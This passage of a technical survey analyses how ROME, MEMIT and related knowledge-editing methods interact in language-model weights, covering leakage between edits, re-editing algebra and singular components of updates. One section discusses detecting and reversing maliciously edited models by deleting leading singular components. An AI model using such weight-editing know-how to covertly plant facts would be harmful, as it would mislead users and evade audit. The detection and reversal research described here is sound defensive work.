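The fourteen values come from seven pairs of facts, each counted in both directions. Some pairs are unsurprising, such as two facts about the University of Washington, but others are odd, such as "Vladimir Mayakovsky" with "Vladimir Bukovsky" and "Mac OS X 10.1" with "Windows 8.1". Hu and colleagues take these pairs as evidence that the facts are closely related, but spelling seems a simpler explanation. In each pair, the two subjects end in the same letters or digits, and so probably in the same token. GPT-J's first MLP works on the token's embedding before attention has added any context, so two subjects with the same last token have identical keys there. Hu and colleagues report that changing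 Mayakovsky's native language to French at this layer also changes Bukovsky's.

ROME edits layer 5 of GPT-J, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name. The list of named pairs covers only layer 0, so we can't tell from it whether these subjects still coincide at layer 5.

Hu and colleagues also find that kurtosis, a measure of how much of the spread comes from rare large values, tends to rise with model size and is higher in early layers. They interpret high kurtosis as a sign of weak superposition. But kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution, not its width, so halving every overlap would leave it unchanged. A few coinciding pairs can also raise it. For example, fourteen ones among 16,242 zeros have a kurtosis of about 1,160, compared with 3 for a bell curve. The distributions at layer 0 are better evidence that larger models separate facts more cleanly, because they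 become more concentrated around zero from GPT2-Small to GPT-J.

A rough extrapolation from one layer suggests that leakage between different subjects does not fully explain why sequential ROME deteriorates from about 32 edits in GPT-J. The fourteen values alone give p a root mean square of 0.029, nearly four times what random keys would give. If layer 5 looked like layer 0, leakage from 32 edits would average about 17% of an edit's output change, against 4% for random keys. Most facts would receive almost no leakage, and a few would receive another fact's entire edit. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why long editing sequences fail. They show that GPT-J's confidence in unrelated facts falls as ROME edits accumulate, but that experiment does not separate leakage from other causes.

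### Leakage and the angle between edits

The leakage factor between two edits differs from the cosine between their input-side directions. The plain cosine between the keys differs from both because it does not involve C.

These three quantities can differ widely for the same pair of edits. Let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and take the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1). The keys are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.98, but the leakage factor between them is exactly 0, so the two edits do not disturb each other. Their input-side directions are parallel to (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.98. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the component that ordinary text uses heavily, so the small difference in the other component dominates.

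Real models show part of this effect. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between raw keys showed no tendency towards 90 degrees, but clustered around 90 degrees after the keys were whitened (multiplied by C^(−1/2)). The whitened angles describe leakage, whereas checking for a direction match requires the angles after multiplication by C⁻¹. None of the works in this section reports those, though they can be computed from the keys and C.

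### What edits of one relation share

No work in this section reports the cosines between output-side directions either, but two experiments in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* give indirect evidence that ROME updates share some structure. Both experiments test stand-alone updates, each made to a fresh model.

In the first experiment, the update is a rank-one matrix, so its rows are all multiples of one vector and each points either along that vector or against it. More than 80% of the rows point the same way in the GPT models, but only about half do in Llama 3. Adding an update whose rows mostly point the same way pushes most rows of W in that direction, which makes them more alike. The average cosine between rows rose by more than 175 times its original value for one relation in GPT2-XL, and by more than 25 times for one relation in GPT-J. It did not increase significantly in Llama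 3.

Each row's sign matches the sign of the corresponding entry in one of the two edit directions, either a or b depending on how the software stores the matrix. In the common implementations, GPT2-XL has one row per entry of the key, and GPT-J has one row per entry of the output.

Vectors can overlap a lot if most of their entries have the same sign. Suppose 80% of each vector's entries are positive and all entries have the same size. Each vector then has a cosine of 0.6 with the vector of all ones, so two such vectors, otherwise random, have a cosine of about 0.36 with each other. Random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.025. The 0.36 is only an illustration, because real entries vary in size and the experiment does not show whether the majority sign is the same for every edit.

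Suppose all edits did share a direction like this. If 100 edits of strength 1 have a cosine of 0.36 between any two on one side and 0 on the other, their sum has one singular value of 6.05 and 99 singular values of 0.8. The large component blends all 100 edits equally. The other 99 components have equal singular values, so the decomposition does not determine their individual directions, and no edit gets a direction match.

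In the second experiment, a classifier used the edited weights to predict which relation an edit concerned, such as a person's native language. For each relation, it was trained on 50 edited matrices and tested on 50 new ones. Principal component analysis first reduced each matrix to 50 numbers. This method subtracts the average matrix, which removes the original weights because they are the same in every sample, so the classifier worked on differences between the updates.

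| Number of relations | Random baseline | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 99.4% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 90.3% | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 56.7% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 64.9% | 57.2% | 26.6% |

These accuracies are far above chance, so edits of one relation share structure, but it is less clear what they share. ROME's key does not depend on the relation, so the classifier must detect the relation from the output-side direction or from the kind of subject it applies to. Edits of one relation also tend to insert similar answers. For instance, an edit to someone's native language always inserts a language. We cannot infer the size of the cosines from the accuracies, because a classifier can succeed with small differences if they are consistent.

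### Two facts about one subject

On the input side, ROME edits to two facts about the same subject have the same key if they use the same random prefixes. In MEMIT, the words before the subject also affect the key, as Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) explain in *MEMIT-Merge*. Words after the subject have no effect, because each token receives information only from earlier ones.

Sun and colleagues put several subjects into different prompt templates and compared the keys at the lowest layer that MEMIT edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each subject's keys were highly similar across all templates, and more than half of the model's attention went to the subject's own tokens. Their method for recovering edited subjects relies on this similarity, since it computes each candidate's key from a generic template rather than from the prompt used in the edit.

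Dong and colleagues measured the distances between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The keys of different facts about John Smith were identical (distance 0) when the template began with the subject ("John Smith's father is …"), and 10.5 apart on average when the relation came first ("The name of the father of John Smith is …"). The keys of different people were about 26 apart on average with either template. If all keys are about equally long and the keys of different people have a cosine of zero or more, a distance of 10.5 corresponds to a cosine of at least about 0.84.

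In ROME, edits with identical keys have identical input-side directions, but edits with similar keys need not have similar ones, as the example with C showed. Nobody has reported how far apart C⁻¹ moves the keys of one subject. If the input-side directions of two edits have a cosine of 0.95 and their output-side directions are orthogonal, two edits of strength 1 give singular values of 1.40 and 0.22. The first component points halfway between the two output-side directions and carries 97.5% of the squared size of the sum. A little noise could hide the second component.

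For a MEMIT batch of n facts with the same key k, the algebra gives an exact result. Write q for kᵀC⁻¹k. The update becomes

(r₁ + … + rₙ)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + nq),

where the r are the residuals. This matrix has rank one, however many facts are in the batch. It changes the output for k by the average residual, scaled by nq / (1 + nq). If the residuals are orthogonal and equally long, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them for two facts and only 0.1 for 100 facts.

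The rank of an update therefore equals the number of distinct keys, which matches the number of edited facts only if no two facts share a key. An update that contains 100 facts about John Smith, all written with his name first, has rank one, like a single edit.

We would also expect such a batch to work badly, and Dong and colleagues found that it does. They took 100 facts from Wikidata, each with a different relation, and assigned them either to 100 different people or all to John Smith. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded in a batch of 100.

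| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

When all the facts in a batch were about one subject, John Smith, success dropped sharply with only two facts and fell below 50% with ten. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored about the same on both datasets (0.52 for one subject and 0.47 for 100 subjects in GPT-J), so the facts about John Smith were not inherently harder. Success was lower when the keys were closer together, in tests at distances of about 0, 10 and 25.

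MEMIT-Merge, the proposed remedy, searches for one target value that makes the model output all the facts about a subject, instead of a separate target value for each fact. It does better, though it is still far from perfect with 100 facts. When the subject comes first in every prompt, the update still has one component per subject. A single output-side vector produces all the facts about that subject jointly, so no decomposition of the weights can separate them.

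### Editing the same fact twice

Suppose ROME edits a fact and later edits the same fact again, with no other edits in between. The key k is the same both times, and so is the input-side vector b, which satisfies bᵀk = 1. Let W₀ be the original weights and v₁ and v₂ the two target values. The first update is

Δ₁ = (v₁ − W₀k)bᵀ.

After this edit the matrix returns v₁ for k, so the second update starts from v₁:

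Δ₂ = (v₂ − v₁)bᵀ.

In the sum, v₁ cancels:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ = (v₂ − W₀k)bᵀ.

The same happens with any number of re-edits. Each update removes the previous target value and inserts its own, so the updates add up to one component that contains only the last target value. Ten re-edits leave the same matrix as a direct edit from the original weights to the tenth target value. The singular components then match the net change, and the weights no longer contain the nine earlier target values.

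This derivation assumes that the key has not changed. It also takes v₂ as given, although the search for v₂ runs on the already edited model. The first edit could therefore leave a trace only through its effect on v₂.

The derivation also holds when the two edits concern different relations. If ROME first changes the Space Needle's location and then its architect, the second update replaces the target value for the location. The location edit survives only if the new value also makes the model state the edited location.

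Edits to other subjects in between make the result less clean. If they have leaked a vector ℓ into the output for k since the first edit, the re-edit starts from v₁ + ℓ and writes (v₂ − v₁ − ℓ)bᵀ. The two updates for this subject then add up to

(v₂ − W₀k − ℓ)bᵀ.

Re-editing makes the output for k exactly v₂ again, because −ℓ cancels the leakage. But the subject's update now contains small, negative copies of other edits' output-side directions, which move it away from its stand-alone version.

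### What MEMIT leaves of the first edit

For a single fact at one layer, MEMIT closes only the fraction g = q/(1 + q) of the gap to the target value, where q is again kᵀC⁻¹k. After the first edit, the output for k is (1 − g)W₀k + gv₁. The second edit closes the same fraction of the new gap, and the output becomes

(1 − g)²W₀k + g(1 − g)v₁ + gv₂.

For g = 0.9, this is 1% of the original output, 9% of the first target value and 90% of the second. The second edit reduces the weight of the first target value from 0.9 to 0.09, so one tenth (1 − g) of the first edit remains. Because both updates have the same input-side direction, this remnant only tilts the output-side direction and does not form a separate component. The tilt is 5.7 degrees if the two target values differ from the original output by orthogonal vectors of equal length.

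The value 0.9 is an example, but we can estimate g. Because MEMIT's C includes the weight λ, the average of q over ordinary text is exactly n/λ, where n is the number of columns of W. With λ = 15,000, an average key has q = 1.09 and g = 0.52 in GPT-J, and q = 0.43 and g = 0.30 in GPT2-XL. MEMIT closes a larger share of the gap in total, because it spreads an edit over several layers and recomputes the gap after each. If each layer's change carries over fully to the last edited layer, MEMIT closes about 79% of the gap in GPT-J and 53% in GPT2-XL, so a re-edit would leave about a fifth of the first edit in GPT-J and almost half in GPT2-XL. Names may have less ordinary keys than average text, in which case MEMIT would close more of the gap and a re-edit would leave less of the first edit.

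Spreading an edit across layers also means that when a fact is re-edited, the two updates may not share exactly the same input-side direction at every layer. Only the lowest edited layer is sure to receive the same key both times. At the edited layers above it, the first edit has shifted the key slightly, so the two updates can form two components.

Some later versions of MEMIT use the term KₚKₚᵀ to protect earlier edits, but it also protects facts that someone now wants to correct. With q = 9, which corresponds to g = 0.9, the first edit works as before, but the second closes only q/(1 + 2q), or 47%, of its gap. The output ends up as 47% of the old target value, 47% of the new one and 5% of the original output. A single batch with both contradictory facts would have produced the same result. To avoid this, an implementation would have to remove the old key from Kₚ before re-editing the fact.

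### Conflicting edits in practice

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested re-editing on GPT2-XL and GPT-J in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. They made pairs of conflicting edits and measured how much the second edit reduced the probability of the answer the first had inserted.

In the simplest case, both edits change the same fact. In the reverse case, the second edit changes the inverse of the relation changed by the first. For example, the first edit makes Jacques the husband of Marie, and the second makes Maurice the wife of Jacques. Marie should then no longer be the answer to "Jacques is the husband of". In the composite case, the two edits are linked by another fact, such as that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language in which Shakespeare wrote from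 French to German.

| Model and method | Same fact | Reverse | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 96.9% | −0.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 32.3% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 94.3% | 0.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 88.9% | −1.2% | 28.8% |

The table shows the fall in the old answer's probability, and a negative number means that it rose. When ROME edits the same fact twice, the old answer almost vanishes, as expected from the telescoping sum. MEMIT leaves more of it, and much more in GPT2-XL than in GPT-J. The estimates of g give the same order, but the agreement is only rough because probabilities do not change in proportion to the layer's output. MEMIT's single edits were also weaker in GPT2-XL, where 79% succeeded, compared with 100% in GPT-J.

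*OneEdit* (2024), which describes a system that combines an edited model with a knowledge graph, claims that repeated ROME and MEMIT edits leave several conflicting versions of a fact in the parameters. This is partly right for MEMIT, because some of the old target value remains in the output. With ROME, if the key is unchanged, the matrix returns one vector for that key and the old target value is gone.

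In the reverse case, the second edit has almost no effect on the old answer. The two edits contradict each other, but their subjects are Marie and Jacques, so they have different keys. ROME writes them as two separate updates, and both stay in the sum. If their directions are nearly orthogonal and their strengths differ enough, each could have its own singular component. A match between a singular direction and an edit therefore does not show whether the model's facts are consistent.

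The composite case also has two different subjects, yet ROME's second edit reduces the old answer's probability by more than a third. Leakage between related keys or changes in later layers could cause this, but Li and colleagues did not measure the keys.

### Editing a fact and restoring it

If someone edits a fact and then edits it back to the original answer, the two updates generally don't cancel. Two ROME edits with the same key sum to (v₂ − W₀k)bᵀ, which is zero only if v₂ equals the original output W₀k. But gradient descent optimizes v₂ to make the original answer very probable, and many vectors do this. The weights therefore keep one component in the direction b, even though the model gives the original answer again.

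Li and colleagues measured the consequences of re-editing using facts that have several correct answers, such as the awards a person has received. They replaced one correct answer with a wrong one, edited the correct answer back, and checked the probability of the other correct answers. After ROME edits, 67% to 79% of these other answers were less probable than in the original model, depending on the model and the dataset. After MEMIT edits, 50% to 72% were.

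These percentages count every decrease, however small, so a random disturbance would already give about 50%. The experiment also doesn't compare re-editing with a single edit straight to the correct answer. Such an edit could lower the other answers just as much by making one answer too strong, and the telescoping sum suggests that this is what happens. Once ROME has restored the answer, the wrong target value affects the weights only through its influence on the search for v₂.

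Li and colleagues tried a remedy that fits this explanation. When MEMIT edited the fact back to three correct answers at once, only 2% to 5% of the other correct answers lost probability. However, the success rate also fell, from 99.7% to 80.3% in the worst case.

Restoring the original weights exactly requires information that the accumulated update does not contain. An editor who has saved W₀k can use it as the second target value, and the second ROME update is then −Δ₁. An editor who has saved Δ₁ can subtract it instead, and OneEdit caches the parameters of each edit. But if ROME has already re-edited the fact, subtracting Δ₁ alone leaves the output W₀k + v₂ − v₁, which is neither the original output nor either target value. The editor has to subtract both updates to return to the original weights.

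## Do the leading singular directions of edited weights contain the edits?

A single ROME edit is often strong enough to stand out from the original weights, and in GPT2-XL it nearly coincides with the first singular component of the edited matrix. In larger models, it matches a lower-ranked component or spreads over several. After 1,000 edits, deleting a large group of leading components still restores many of the original answers, but this result applies only to the group as a whole. Nobody seems to have measured whether single components match single edits in an accumulated update.

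### The missing measurement

One could test this directly by making T edits, saving every applied update, decomposing their sum, and computing the product of cosines for each pair of edit and component. A search of the literature found no study that reports these numbers, though one may exist.

Some work comes close to answering this question. Cai and Cao compare the singular vectors of individual updates with one another to measure how much the edits overlap. After 1,500 edits, they also apply the summed update to the edits' keys, which tests for a functional match. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) writes an update as a weighted sum of products uᵢvⱼᵀ, where u and v are singular vectors of the original weights. The coefficients show which parts of the original matrix an update touches, but two different edits can touch the same parts.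 *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's own principal directions drift during sequential editing, but this finding does not concern the directions of the edits.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Some comes from the edited matrix, which still includes the original weights, and some from the accumulated update alone.

### One ROME edit in the edited matrix

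In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues consider someone who receives a maliciously edited model without the original weights or any record of the edit. They reason that an update must be very prominent in the matrix to make the model state the new fact, so the leading components of the edited matrix should resemble the update.

To check this, they made single ROME edits from ten relations and compared each update with the leading components of the edited matrix. Their score is the largest cosine between a row of the update and a row of the component. Both matrices are rank-one, so the rows of each are all multiples of one vector, and the score compares either their input directions or their output directions, but not both. It compares output directions in GPT2-XL, but may compare input directions in GPT-J and Llama 3, depending on how the software stores the matrix.

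| Component | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

An update on its own always matches its single component, so the table measures how strong an edit is compared with the original weights. An edit much stronger than every original component becomes the first component of the edited matrix. If an original component is about as strong as the edit, the two can blend. A weaker edit ranks lower or cannot be distinguished from the many original components of similar size. In GPT2-XL, the edits are clearly strong enough to come first.

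Singular vectors are orthogonal, so the squared cosines between one update and all of them sum to at most 1, and each can be read as the share of the update that lies along that vector. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the first component in GPT-J accounts for about 64% of an update on average, and the second for about 25%. In Llama 3, the first four account for 10%, 26%, 12% and 15%, and the first fifteen together account for 78%.

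Youssef and colleagues conclude that a combination of several components encodes an edit in Llama 3. The average cosines fit that reading, but they would also fit if each edit had a component largely to itself, ranked second for one edit and fourth for another, depending on the edit's strength. The standard deviations suggest that the rank does vary. For the second component, the average is 0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so some updates must match this component well and others hardly at all. Cosines for individual edits would show which reading is correct.

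### Deleting the leading components

If the leading components contain the edit, deleting them should undo it. Youssef and colleagues decompose the edited matrix, delete the k components with the largest singular values, and replace the matrix in the model with the sum of the rest. They call this a bottom-rank approximation. It requires no training or information about the edit.

They tested it on 310 single ROME edits from 31 CounterFact relations. An edit counts as reversed if the model's next token matches the original model's. The table gives the share of reversed edits.

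| Components deleted (k) | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 32.3% | 5.5% | 31.9% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 75.8% | 61.0% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 91.3% | 77.7% | 73.2% | 59.7% |
| 15 | 93.9% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 62.6% |

The results follow the similarity scores closely. Deleting one component reverses most edits in GPT2-XL, and deleting two does so in GPT-J. In Llama 3, deleting the second, third and fourth components raises the share of edits reversed by 23, 16 and 16 percentage points, roughly in line with the 26%, 12% and 15% of an average update that these components contain.

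Removing an edit is easier than restoring the old answer. With 15 components deleted, only 2.3% of the edits in GPT-J still produced the new answer, but 19% of the outputs matched neither the new answer nor the original one. An output can differ from the original only in wording. After one reversal in GPT2-XL, for example, the model called David Beckham a "footballer" instead of a "soccer player". In Qwen2.5, 24.5% of the edits still produced the new answer. The full distribution over next tokens also moved back towards the original. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which measures how much two distributions differ, fell from 11.6 to 0.2 in GPT-J and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5.

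The deleted components also contain parts of the original weights, but Llama 3 models with 15 components deleted did about as well as the edited models on six language tasks. The original components can still matter. For edits made with MEND, which uses a trained network to produce the update, deleting one component from each edited matrix of GPT-J reversed 71% of the edits, while deleting two reversed only 11%.

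Youssef and colleagues also used this difference to detect editing. They took 100 Wikipedia passages unrelated to any edit and generated a few tokens from each at every k from 0 to 15. In GPT-J, the unedited weights gave an average of 1.4 different continuations per passage, and the edited weights gave 2.5. An edit near the top of the list therefore affects text unrelated to it.

### From one edit to a thousand

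MEMIT and AlphaEdit divide each edit among several layers, and Youssef and colleagues delete k components from every edited matrix at once. They tested 1,000 edits made in a single batch and 1,000 made in ten successive batches of 100, excluding edits that had failed. The table shows the largest share of edits reversed, with the k that achieved it in brackets.

| Method and model | Single edits | One batch of 1,000 | Ten batches of 100 |
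|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) | 81% (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) | 62% (1,165) |

Applying the 1,000 edits in ten batches instead of one barely changes the share of reversed edits. The sequence has only ten steps, so the test provides little evidence about long runs of single edits.

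The best k can be far larger than the number of directions that the edits occupy, as the column for single edits shows. One AlphaEdit edit adds a matrix of rank one to each edited layer, yet the best reversal deletes 475 of 1,600 components in GPT2-XL and 2,162 of 4,096, more than half, in Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes the edits less pronounced. A weak update has no component of its own but contributes a little to many of the original components, so only a very large deletion removes enough of it. They tested the models' other abilities only with k = 15, so we don't know what a model can still do after losing half of the components in several layers.

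The best k is also poorly determined. With single MEMIT edits in Mistral-7B, the share of reversed edits stays between about 70% and 75% for every k from 35 to 60, so the location of the maximum depends on a few edits. The difference between 1,065 and 565 in Qwen2.5 may also be due only to a few edits.

### Why removing a group does not show a one-to-one match

Deleting the first k components has the same effect as multiplying the edited matrix W′ by a projection:

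W′ − (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ) = (I − UₖUₖᵀ)W′,

where the columns of Uₖ are the first k left singular vectors. The projection UₖUₖᵀ depends only on the space that these vectors span. If we rotate the k vectors among themselves in any way, so that none of them resembles its former self, the result of the deletion is exactly the same. Experiments of this kind can therefore reveal a subspace match at most.

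The sum of the two edits discussed earlier, which have strength 1 and a cosine of 0.1 on both sides, has two components, each a blend of both edits. Deleting both components removes both edits, but this would also happen if each edit had its own component. The two cases differ only when we delete one component. If C is again the identity matrix, the sum returns a₁ + 0.1a₂ for the first key before the deletion. After we delete the leading component, it returns 0.45a₁ − 0.45a₂ for the first key and the same vector with the opposite sign for the second. The deletion has weakened both edits by about half and added interference. If each edit had its own component, the deletion would have removed one edit and left the other unchanged.

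A convincing experiment would delete the components of the accumulated update one at a time and record which edits fail. For T edits, this gives a T-by-T table of components against edits. If components matched edits one to one, each row and column would contain one failure.

The GPT-J result is evidence against a one-to-one match. If each of the 1,000 edits in the batch had its own component in every edited layer, deleting 105 components from each matrix could completely remove only about a tenth of the edits. It could partially remove somewhat more if the leading components matched different edits in different layers. But 59% of the edits returned to the original answer. The leading components must have contributed to many edits at once, unless deleting original components helped restore the answers.

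Jiang, Chen and colleagues also assume that one component can hold several facts. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), they reverse chosen edits from a set of 100 by shrinking entries within the leading singular vectors instead of deleting whole components.

### Shrinking the large singular values

If we have a copy of the original weights, we can subtract them from the edited weights and work on the accumulated update alone. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* to protect a model's general abilities during long sequences of edits. Their method, PRUNE, reduces the update's largest singular values and leaves all its singular vectors unchanged.

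Ma and colleagues ask how far the key of an unrelated fact would have to move for the edited matrix to return the old value. They prove an upper bound on this distance that rises with the matrix's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. As edits accumulate, the largest singular value grows and the smallest hardly changes, so the bound gets looser, though this does not prove that the damage itself grows. They also find that model performance tends to collapse when the condition number rises sharply.

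They then looked for what made the accumulated update grow. The table shows the update's largest singular value for CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, made one at a time.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT (one of the edited layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.25 | 7.46 |
| 50 | 11.38 | 15.63 |
| 100 | 15.62 | 23.39 |
| 200 | 57.61 | 935 |

PRUNE takes the largest singular value of the original weights, σ_max, as a threshold. Any singular value σ of the accumulated update that exceeds it becomes

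σ_max + log_α(σ / σ_max),

and smaller values stay unchanged. The base α of the logarithm sets how strongly the method shrinks the excess. For Llama 2 on CounterFact, Ma and colleagues use α = 1.2 with ROME and α = e (about 2.72) with MEMIT. If σ_max were 10, the value 57.61 would shrink to 19.6 and the value 935 to 14.5. The last step adds the restrained update to the original weights.

For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, Ma and colleagues report that when PRUNE was applied once at the end of the sequence, 99% of edits still worked after 100 CounterFact edits and 57% after 500. Applying PRUNE several times during the sequence raised the 500-edit figure to 85%. The criterion is lenient, as an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one.

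A harder dataset, ConceptEdit, changes the definitions of concepts instead of single facts. These are the results for ROME on Llama 2 7B.

| Edits | Successful edits, ROME | Successful edits, with PRUNE | Reasoning score, ROME | Reasoning score, with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 89.4% |
| 50 | 55.4% | 56.5% | 20.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 46.2% | 12.3% | 90.8% |
| 200 | 10.1% | 35.8% | 0% | 72.9% |

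PRUNE helps general ability most, but it also helps the edits. At 200 edits, nearly two thirds still fail.

### Do large singular values hold redundant information?

Ma and colleagues explain their results by saying that the large singular values often contain redundant information from overfitting, so shrinking them does little harm. As an extreme example, they imagine N edits that all change the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" to "Biden". If each edit adds the same matrix, the sum is N times that matrix, and its singular value is N times that of a single edit.

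The example would apply only if the editor computed every update on the original model and then added them all. In sequential ROME, repeated edits of one fact add up to a single update, however large N is. MEMIT closes a fraction g of the remaining gap with each edit, so the sum approaches 1/g times the first update. With the earlier estimate of g = 0.30 for an average key in GPT2-XL, that limit is 3.3 times the first update.

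Edits of different facts can still be redundant in the looser sense of sharing a direction, but shared directions alone cannot explain the measured growth. The largest singular value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the largest singular values of its parts, so if the second 100 edits resembled the first 100, the value could at most double. It grew by a factor of 3.7 with ROME and 40 with MEMIT. The sum of the second hundred MEMIT updates must have had a largest singular value of at least 912, which requires an average of more than 9 per update, more than the value for the first ten updates combined. Later updates were either much larger than earlier ones or aligned in a way that the earlier ones were not, and for MEMIT the increase is so large that size must account for most of it.

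The results with PRUNE also indicate that the excess interferes with the edits and does not merely duplicate what the model already knew. On ConceptEdit, removing the excess raised the success rate from 10% to 36% at 200 edits, whereas removing a duplicate would have left it unchanged. In another experiment that supports this, Ma and colleagues made 200 ROME edits to Llama 2 and recorded the final matrix's outputs for the keys of the first 100 edits. In a two-dimensional plot, these outputs lay far from the values that the edits had stored, and PRUNE brought them back close. This is a rough test of a functional match, since two dimensions cannot show the whole distance, but it suggests that much of what lies in the largest components is leakage from later edits into the keys of earlier ones.

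Edits can also survive the shrinking of a component that they use. In the earlier example, 100 edits of strength 1 have orthogonal input sides and a cosine of 0.36 between any two output sides. The leading component, with a singular value of 6.05, contains the part that all edits share. If we delete this component, each edit keeps 80% of the length of its output change (with C equal to the identity), and the new direction has a cosine of 0.80 with the original. Most edits would probably still work, because the search for the target value makes the new answer very probable and leaves some margin. But the deleted component was not redundant, since it held 37% of the squared size of every edit.

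If the leading component consists of one oversized edit, the success rate is even less informative. Shrinking that component could ruin this edit and improve all the others, and losing one edit would hardly lower the average over 100. Finding out what the large components contain would require a list of which edits fail when each component is shrunk, but Ma and colleagues report only averages.

A variant of the shrinking function halves the distance between a large singular value and σ_max, which would turn 57.61 into 33.8 if σ_max were 10. When the number of edits was large, this variant was clearly worse than the logarithm, which shrinks more severely, for both the edits and the model's other abilities. We would expect this if most of the excess over σ_max is harmful.

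### Keeping only the leading vectors

*AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It addresses the same problem, that both new edits and existing knowledge degrade as the number of edits grows. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, it found that an update still edits well if one keeps only its top singular vectors, and within those vectors only the entries with the largest absolute values.

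PRUNE shrinks the largest components of the update, while AdaEdit keeps them and drops the rest. Both can preserve the edits because PRUNE never removes a component. After shrinking, the update's largest components still point the same way as before and are at least as large as the largest component of the original weights. Both results are consistent with leading components that carry a good part of many edits at an exaggerated size.

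What AdaEdit's result shows about individual edits depends on whether the matrix comes from one edit or a batch. A matrix from a single ROME edit has only one component, so keeping the top singular vectors changes nothing. With a batch, a few leading vectors could preserve a few strong edits or what all the edits share, and a success rate alone doesn't show which.

The other half of the finding, that a few entries suffice, would be more interesting if it held. Each entry of a right singular vector corresponds to one unit inside the MLP, and each entry of a left singular vector to one coordinate of the hidden state. If every edit used only a few entries, two edits could share a component and still use different entries. Jiang and colleagues base their selective reversal on this idea.

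However, this kind of trimming can work even if a vector is not sparse. Suppose the entries of a long vector follow a bell curve. The largest 10% of the entries hold 44% of its squared length. A vector that keeps only these entries has a cosine of 0.66 with the full vector, and keeping 25% raises the cosine to 0.85. Rescaling the trimmed vector to its original length restores the strength of the update. A strong edit could well survive this trimming, whether or not the model stores facts sparsely. To demonstrate sparsity, the real singular vectors would have to retain more of their squared length than this when trimmed by the same amount.

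### When one edit takes the first component

In one case, a leading component almost certainly matches an individual edit, because of an error in the original ROME software. Researchers running long sequences of edits had noticed that editing certain facts always broke the model immediately. After such a "disabling edit", the model may repeat a single word endlessly, fail at other tasks and forget earlier edits. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these edits to the way the software computes the key.

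ROME's formula uses one key k throughout, averaged over several texts that precede the subject. The released software used the averaged key in some places and in others a key k′ from the bare prompt, without any preceding text. The update it computed was

(v\* − Wk′)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k′).

In the correct formula, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive and is small only if k is small after whitening. In the faulty version, the denominator is a product of two different vectors. This product can come close to zero and make the update huge, even when the vectors look alike.

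The matrix C from an earlier example, diagonal with entries 100 and 1, shows how easily this happens. Let the averaged key k be (10, 1) and the bare prompt's key k′ be (10, −0.9). Their cosine is 0.98, but the correct denominator is 2 and the faulty one is 0.1, so the input-side vector b has the right direction but is 20 times too long. The edit still works perfectly for the bare prompt, because bᵀk′ is exactly 1. For the averaged key, bᵀk is 20, so the layer changes its output by 20 times the intended amount. Leakage into every other key is also 20 times too large.

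Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J and measured the size of each update. With the original software, the edits formed two clusters, one with far larger updates than normal. Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, and its updates are orders of magnitude smaller than the abnormal ones. A second version, p-ROME, uses the bare key throughout and also avoids the abnormal updates, so the problem came from mixing the two keys rather than from using either one.

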